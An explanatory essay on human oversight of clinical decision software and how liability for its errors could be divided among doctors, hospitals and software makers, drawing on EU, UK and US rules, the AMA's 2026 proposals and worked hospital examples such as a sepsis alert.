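It is reasonable to make a doctor check a summary of a conversation from ten minutes earlier, because the doctor was there. A hospital could test how well this works by comparing a sample of signed notes with the recordings. The same rule is much harsher on a doctor who has to approve a prediction from a model they cannot examine. Making that doctor ultimately responsible gives them no more information or time, and could turn them into a liability sink.

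### Expertise, authority and time

The table compares what each rule requires of the person who reviews the software's advice.

| Rule | Must the person have expertise? | Must they have authority? | Must they have time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, competence and training | Yes, to disregard, override or reverse the output | Not stated, though "necessary support" could include it |
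| GDPR, Article 22 | Not in the article, but regulators expect competence | Not in the article, but regulators expect power to change the decision | Not stated, though regulators expect a review of all relevant data |
| FDA exemption | The software must be for health professionals | Assumed, since the software may not replace their judgement | Indirectly, since software for urgent decisions does not qualify |
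| California's SB 1120 | Yes, a licence and competence in the clinical issues | Yes, only they may deny care as medically unnecessary | Not stated, but they must consider the patient's history |
| State rules that make the clinician responsible | Usually just a licence | Usually assumed | Generally no |

Legislators may have avoided setting a minimum review time because no single figure would suit both a blurred X-ray and a six-month hospital record. A fixed minimum could also waste time on easy cases or delay urgent treatment. But a law could require the deployer to work out how long a proper review takes and employ enough people to do it. If the sepsis software raised 40 alerts a night and each needed a 15-minute visit, the hospital would need to provide ten hours of a doctor's time each night. A junior doctor covering four wards could not do all those visits, even with formal authority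 to override the software.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies of this kind and concluded that they can do harm. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes.
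3. The condition therefore gives little protection, but governments can still point to it to justify using the algorithm.
4. Oversight policies thus legitimise faulty software, and allow agencies and vendors to avoid answering for the harm it does.

Green wants institutions to take over most of the work that these policies give to individuals. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote his call for "a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight". Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirically that any planned human oversight would work. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

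The second step is too strong as a general claim. The earlier studies include many failures, but when most radiologists disagreed with the AI about a child's fracture, the radiologists were usually right. People seem able to catch some kinds of error when they have independent information and enough freedom to use it. The step still holds for many policies, because they do not require anyone to check whether people have that information and freedom.

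Cigna illustrates the third and fourth steps, because a doctor's signature made its batch rejections look like medical judgements. Robodebt is a counterexample, because the Australian government adopted it without promising that an official would review each debt. Removing the officers made the scheme worse, so a rule that kept them would have helped many people, even if the officers had missed some errors. Green's public review might have helped more, because it could have exposed the income averaging that officials left out of the proposal to Cabinet.

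Kandikatla and Radeljić prefer to match human involvement to risk. A person would review individual outputs where the risk is high or medium, as in clinical decision support. For low-risk work, such as processing reports of minor side effects in a drug trial, the software would run by itself and pass unusual cases to a person. This would keep reviewers from wasting attention on trivial cases. But Kandikatla and Radeljić don't answer Green's objection, because they rely most on human review where a missed error does the most harm, without showing that reviewers can find the errors.

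### Oversight as something to design

A better reply to Green is that people often fail as overseers because of how their work is arranged, which an employer can change. According to Gaube and colleagues, oversight can work only if the overseer has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. The overseer must also have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and intervening must be feasible given the effort and delay involved.

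Three of the cases described earlier each failed a different condition. Beebe lacked the authority to override the alert, Cigna's doctors lacked time to review the files, and the Dutch civil servants did not know the reasons for the score. Training about automation bias would have done little to help any of them.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template in which an organisation writes down who oversees the software, what they can see, when they should intervene and whom they should tell. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, they found that two people were officially overseers, so each might leave the checking to the other. Finding this before the software is in use takes little effort, and the employer can fix it by dividing the duties more clearly.

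A completed template shows only what an organisation intends to do. Gaube and colleagues admit that it is difficult to test whether oversight meets legal requirements, because the criteria are hard to measure and standard methods may not capture how people, software and organisations affect each other. They also agree with Green that merely having an overseer can create an illusion of control.

Both sides want evidence that oversight works, but they disagree mainly about what should happen when that evidence is missing. Green would not let the agency use the algorithm, while under the AI Act a deployer can appoint competent people and start using the system without first measuring how many errors they catch.

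### Proof before deployment

A regulator could ask a hospital to test how well its staff oversee the sepsis software before using it on patients. The staff who will use the software would work through 1,000 past cases with known outcomes at the pace of a normal shift. The hospital would then compare their decisions with the software's advice and with the decisions similar staff made without the software.

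Suppose the staff do as well as the better reviewer in the earlier table, who corrected 40 of the software's 50 errors and left about 20 errors in all, including wrong overrides. With only 50 software errors in the test, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Even at 67%, with the same rate of wrong overrides, review would leave about 26 errors instead of 50, so the hospital would have good evidence that review helps.

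Planting more errors would shorten the hospital's test, but the result would probably overstate how well staff catch errors in normal work. If 30% of the recommendations were wrong, the hospital would need only about 170 cases to include 50 errors. Staff would soon learn to distrust the software, however, and would probably check it more carefully than they would on a ward where it is nearly always right. Knowing that they are being tested could also make them more careful.

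Written cases also leave out the work of examining the patient. The hospital could partly make up for this by running the software on current patients for a few months without showing staff its predictions. This would show how often the software and the staff make mistakes on the same patients. The hospital could then measure what staff do when they see the alerts in a limited launch, with independent doctors checking a random sample of both accepted and rejected advice.

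The test covers expertise better than authority or time, so the regulator should ask for other evidence about those:

- *Authority.* The hospital would name the people on each shift who can override the software without permission. If they need approval, it would show how quickly the approving doctor responds at night. It would also explain what happens to staff who override an alert and turn out to be wrong.
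- *Time.* It would compare the expected number of alerts, and the time a proper check takes, with the staff available on its busiest shifts.
- *Stopping.* It would state how many missed cases or false alarms would make it suspend the software, and who would make that decision.

A small hospital could not easily afford the full test. Several hospitals could share one, or the software company could run it, because similar doctors using the same screen should recognise roughly the same errors. Authority and staffing differ between hospitals, but each hospital can assess these by checking its rota and timing its staff. It would need to repeat at least part of the test after a major software update, and every year or two in case its staff had lost the skill to judge the advice.

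If the staff fail the test, the hospital could give them better information or more time and test them again, or use the software only for cases they can judge. If the software has done well enough in trials, the hospital could also answer for the results itself and let the software decide alone, as a clinic might with the diabetic eye screening described earlier. California's SB 1120 bars insurers from letting software alone refuse care as medically unnecessary, so an insurer whose reviewers failed the test would have to improve the review or stop using the software for such refusals.

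## Making hospitals and software makers share liability

Compensation rules, like regulation, can influence hospitals and software companies, because an organisation that expects to pay for an injury has a reason to prevent it. At present, patients find it easiest to bring claims over the doctor's conduct, even though the doctor can often do the least about a software error.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

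Economists who study law often argue that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents. Making another party liable leads to more expensive precautions, or to none if that party cannot prevent the harm.

The company should pay if the patient in the ward example dies of sepsis because of a fault in its model. Suppose it trained the model on records that included few people taking beta blockers, which slow the heart. The model relies heavily on a fast heart rate, so it scores these patients too low and the junior doctor sees no alert. If 100 hospitals use the software, the company could correct it once for, say, £300,000, or £3,000 per hospital. Each hospital might spend £40,000 finding the fault in its own records, or £4 million across all 100.

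The hospital is usually responsible for a bad installation. Suppose its laboratory changes the code for lactate, a substance that often rises in the blood during sepsis, and nobody updates the link to the software. The software then calculates every score without lactate. The hospital could have found the error in a day by running a few test patients through the system after the change. The company could not see the laboratory's codes, but it could have programmed a warning for when an expected result stopped arriving. If it left out such a cheap safeguard, it should pay part of the damages.

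Now suppose the software works and the alert appears. The nurse phones to say that the patient is confused and has cold, mottled skin, but the junior doctor dismisses the alert without coming to the ward. A five-minute examination would probably have revealed the danger, so the doctor was best placed to prevent the death. If the doctor had 40 alerts to deal with that night, however, the hospital was best placed to prevent it, because only the hospital could have arranged more staff.

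This reasoning is harder to apply in court than in an invented example, because a judge sees one death and has to estimate costs that the company and the hospital know much better. The reasoning also doesn't help a patient whose injury nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

### Five ways to divide the cost

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the patient must prove | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
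| Employer and hospital liability | The hospital | Negligence by its staff, or by the hospital in choosing, installing or staffing the software | Test the software locally and employ enough staff |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the injury, but not carelessness | Test, correct and warn |
| Common enterprise liability | The company and hospital jointly, and possibly the doctor | That their joint activity wrongly caused the injury, but not which of them was at fault | Watch each other's work |
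| Pooled or no-fault compensation | A fund that members or taxpayers pay into | That the injury falls within the scheme | Depends on whether unsafe members pay more |
| Contract terms | Whoever agreed to bear the loss | The same as without the contract | Weaker for whoever passes the loss on |

A claim about the hospital's own conduct, unlike one against it as the doctor's employer, does not depend on finding the doctor at fault. In the lactate example, the family could show that nobody tested the link, without accusing anyone on the ward. California is moving in this direction. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, write that hospitals and clinics there will be accountable, along with developers, for how AI behaves at the bedside. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), one new state law requires health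 facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI.

Product liability suits the beta blocker fault best. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products, subject to some defences, as Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains. But courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act, according to Marks & Clerk's *Doctors bots and the buck*. Even if software were a product, a program that misses one case of sepsis in five is not necessarily defective, because no test catches every case. The family would need to show that the program missed patients it should have caught.

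Under common enterprise liability, a court treats separate organisations as one because they worked together. The family could recover the full amount without working out whose mistake it was. The company and the hospital would each have a reason to warn the other about problems, but sharing the damages can also weaken the incentive to fix them. Suppose a £60,000 precaution by the hospital would prevent £100,000 of damages. The hospital would take it if it had to pay all the damages, but might not if it paid half, because it would then save only £50,000. Dividing the damages according to fault afterwards solves this, if someone can establish who was at fault.

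Smith, an ethics researcher at the University of Bristol, proposes a separate pool for each AI system, which the developer and the clinical users would agree on before anyone used the system. An injured patient would claim from the pool, and a court could examine the legal questions between the members later. Each member would contribute according to its own liability, unlike members of a common enterprise. Smith argues that developers owe patients a duty of care because they choose to build these systems and can foresee that the advice will affect treatment. She adds that English negligence law may protect developers anyway, since a court could treat the clinician's decision as a new act that breaks the chain of causation.

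Smith accepts that a pool does not itself make software safer, but expects the cost of contributing to encourage safer design and use. It can do so only if members responsible for more of the harm pay more. A pool for one program may have few members, so a single patient who needs lifelong care could exhaust it.

A no-fault scheme goes further and pays injured patients whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme covers treatment injuries this way, and in return patients generally cannot sue for compensation. This helps patients whose injuries nobody could reasonably have prevented. However, it removes lawsuits that might have exposed faults in the software, so someone else has to investigate.

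Contracts can undo any of these arrangements. An indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses, might require the company to pay for its model's errors or require the hospital to repay the company. If the hospital had to repay the company in the beta blocker example, the company would have little financial reason to spend £300,000 on the correction. Large hospital groups can refuse such terms, but a small practice usually has to accept what the company offers.

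KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece, says that a "disclaim everything" approach to liability worked when software only scheduled appointments but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. It asks companies to make clear performance claims, define the intended use and offer real indemnification, and advises investors to ask how a company divides liability with clinicians. A company that has tested its product thoroughly can afford to offer an indemnity, so a refusal gives the hospital some evidence that the testing was inadequate.

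### What doctors' organisations asked for in 2026

On 13 October, the American Medical Association (AMA) released a voluntary framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks with some independence. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, by Kallur, summarises the framework as saying that accountability should depend on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This is close to the cheapest-preventer principle, though it also considers what each participant knew.

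An AMA brief later that month gave physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm, according to Vaidya's *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). The brief also targeted indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026).

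Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the association asked in November for more protection, through federal and state laws covering physicians when AI they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require the use of a tool would be responsible for its harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

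The rule on compulsory tools is sound, because the institution, not the doctor, chose the tool. The insurance requirement is also useful, because a start-up with no assets has little to lose from a large claim. An insurer would have reason to charge more for a badly tested product.

However, the policy also protects physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Read broadly, the two protections would cover doctors whether or not they followed the software. In the example of the ignored warning sign, the alert was correct and the hospital had installed the software properly. If the law also protected the doctor who dismissed the alert, the family might have nobody to sue. It would be better to say that overriding software is not in itself negligent, but that failing to examine a patient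 who may be seriously ill still can be.

In Britain, Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing negligence claims, asked the government to classify AI systems clearly as products. Its report *Closing the AI Liability Gap*, quoted by Pulse Today, argued that clinicians could face claims for rejecting good AI advice as well as for following bad advice.

Classifying AI as a product is better for patients than a broad shield because it gives them another party to sue and leaves their claim against the doctor intact. It would not help much with the lactate error, where the fault was in the hospital's installation.

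Both organisations speak for doctors. Medical Protection also helps members with the cost of claims, so it would save money if software companies paid more of them. The AMA has resisted duties on its members before. The AMA principles document says that it opposed a 2022 federal proposal on discrimination by algorithms. The government later adopted a version that requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such harm. The AMA's argument about control may still be right despite its interest in the outcome, because doctors can ask a vendor whether it tested for bias but could hardly have discovered alone that a program used spending to represent illness.

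### How hospitals, device makers and patients might respond

According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because opaque software makes flaws hard to find. AdvaMed, which represents American device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It also opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. These positions concern monitoring more than the proposed shield, but they show that liability is hard to divide because each side wants the other to do more of the monitoring.

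Neither hospitals nor software makers can do all of the monitoring. A company can compare results from many hospitals and notice a rare fault, but it needs the hospitals to report what happened to their patients. Quarterly Medical Law Review notes that British rules introduced in June 2025 already require makers of medical devices to have a monitoring plan, investigate serious problems and inform customers. AdvaMed's objection is reasonable for a program that sorts appointment letters, but much less so for one that decides which patients doctors see first.

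Patients' lawyers have good reason to oppose shielding doctors from liability, even if they welcome claims against companies, because the shield would remove the easiest defendant before the others became easier to sue. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. But the argument that the doctor makes the final decision can still protect a company, as it did in *Sampson v. HeartWise*. Legislators could answer the lawyers' objection by shielding doctors only when the patient has a workable claim against an insured company or hospital.

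### Would a shield make doctors careless?

The main objection to a shield is that doctors who cannot be sued have less reason to check the advice. The experiments described earlier only partly support this, since accountability made students more careful with an automated aid but had no clear effect on professional pilots. Neither experiment involved the threat of a lawsuit.

A shield against liability would also leave doctors accountable to their employer, who could still question them, and to the regulator, who could still suspend them. English hospitals already pay the damages for their doctors' negligence, and few people think this makes the doctors careless. A shield might go further, though, by also sparing doctors the finding of negligence.

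The effect of this protection depends on what "used as intended" means. If the instructions tell doctors to examine the patient before acting on an alert, those who skip the examination lose the protection, so they still have a reason to do it. But the company writes the instructions, and it could tell doctors to verify every recommendation against the full record. Nobody has time to do that, so the protection would then cover almost no one.

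A law could instead protect doctors only from errors that they could not reasonably have found. In the gentamicin order from an earlier section, the software used a kidney test from before the operation. If the screen showed the date of the test, the doctor should have noticed it and would get no protection. If the software hid the date or used a wrong formula, the law would protect the doctor. The AMA's example, in which software relies on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot verify, fits this version well.

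A limited shield might even improve decisions, because doctors who were protected for reasonable overrides would feel less pressure to accept doubtful flags. If some states adopt a shield, researchers could compare how often doctors catch planted errors before and after the change, both in those states and in states without one.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU has already done much of what Medical Protection wants. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including software that runs on a remote server, as a product. Companies that build AI into medical devices or patient apps count as manufacturers, according to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the previous rules will still govern claims about older products for years.

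The patient must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. When a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

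This could decide the beta blocker case. The family could point to the patient's symptoms and the missing alert, then ask for the company's test results for people on these drugs. The company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured patient, though a contract may let it recover money from a hospital. The directive would help less with the lactate error, unless the missing warning counted as a defect. It would not affect a claim against a doctor who ignored a warning sign.

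The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover such claims. In some cases, courts would have presumed a link between a defendant's carelessness and what an AI system did or failed to do. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims against hospitals and doctors who use AI therefore still depend on each country's own law. Britain has left the EU, so neither directive would have helped the family in the English ward example.

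### Prescription renewals in Utah

A trial in Utah lets AI renew some prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. This could help patients who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment, and renewing an established drug is usually less risky than choosing a new one. But it also makes software makers' usual defences much weaker, because the learned intermediary doctrine hardly applies when no doctor stands between the advice and the patient.

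Suppose the software renews a drug that has become dangerous because the patient's kidneys are failing. The doctor who first prescribed it may have been right at the time and may not know about the renewal. The pharmacist might catch the error, but may not have recent blood results. The operator could have prevented it most easily, by asking about new illnesses and refusing to renew without a recent kidney test. The operator should therefore be liable for the error and carry enough insurance to pay for it. The state should be politically accountable for allowing the trial and for choosing which drugs it covers, even if patients cannot easily sue it.

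A doctor who supervises such a system from a distance could still become a liability sink if their name appears on every renewal. It is fair to hold them accountable for the rules they approved and the samples they checked, but not for a decision they never saw.

### What the logs must record

These arrangements can divide liability fairly only if someone can establish what went wrong. In the ward example, investigators would need different records for each kind of error.

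| Error | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Fault in the model | The software version, the data it used, the score and the alert level |
| Bad installation | The data the hospital sent and the software received, any missing results, and who changed the settings |
| Ignored warning sign | When the alert appeared, who saw it, what they did and why, and how many other alerts they had |

The software must also record scores that did not trigger an alert, or the family of a patient with an undetected infection would find no entry. The company should keep each old version of the model, because investigators cannot reliably reproduce a decision with software that has since changed. The hospital needs to keep its own copy of the log for as long as a patient can sue.

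The diagnostic program built by Bao and colleagues, described earlier, shows how a detailed log can help trace errors. The program records its probabilities, each question, the patient data behind the answer and the rule that led to an action. In a test on past emergency admissions, it was correct in 98.5% of the cases where it was most confident. Four confident diagnoses were wrong, and the researchers traced each to a single imaging report.

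That shows an investigator where to look, but not who was at fault. The radiologist may have written a misleading report, or the program may have given a good report too much weight. Someone would have to read the report and the scan to find out.

Rerunning a case with different data can also expose an installation error. When the researchers removed two blood tests for pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, accuracy in patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points. If a hospital's software had stopped receiving those tests, investigators could restore them and see whether the diagnosis changed.

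Detailed logs can put pressure on staff. A record of how long each doctor looked at an alert can help a court, but a manager could use it to set speed targets, as with the scorecards at Cigna. Doctors who expect that may leave alerts open while they do something else, which would make the log misleading. The hospital could avoid this by using individual viewing times only to investigate injuries and audit random samples, not in performance reviews.
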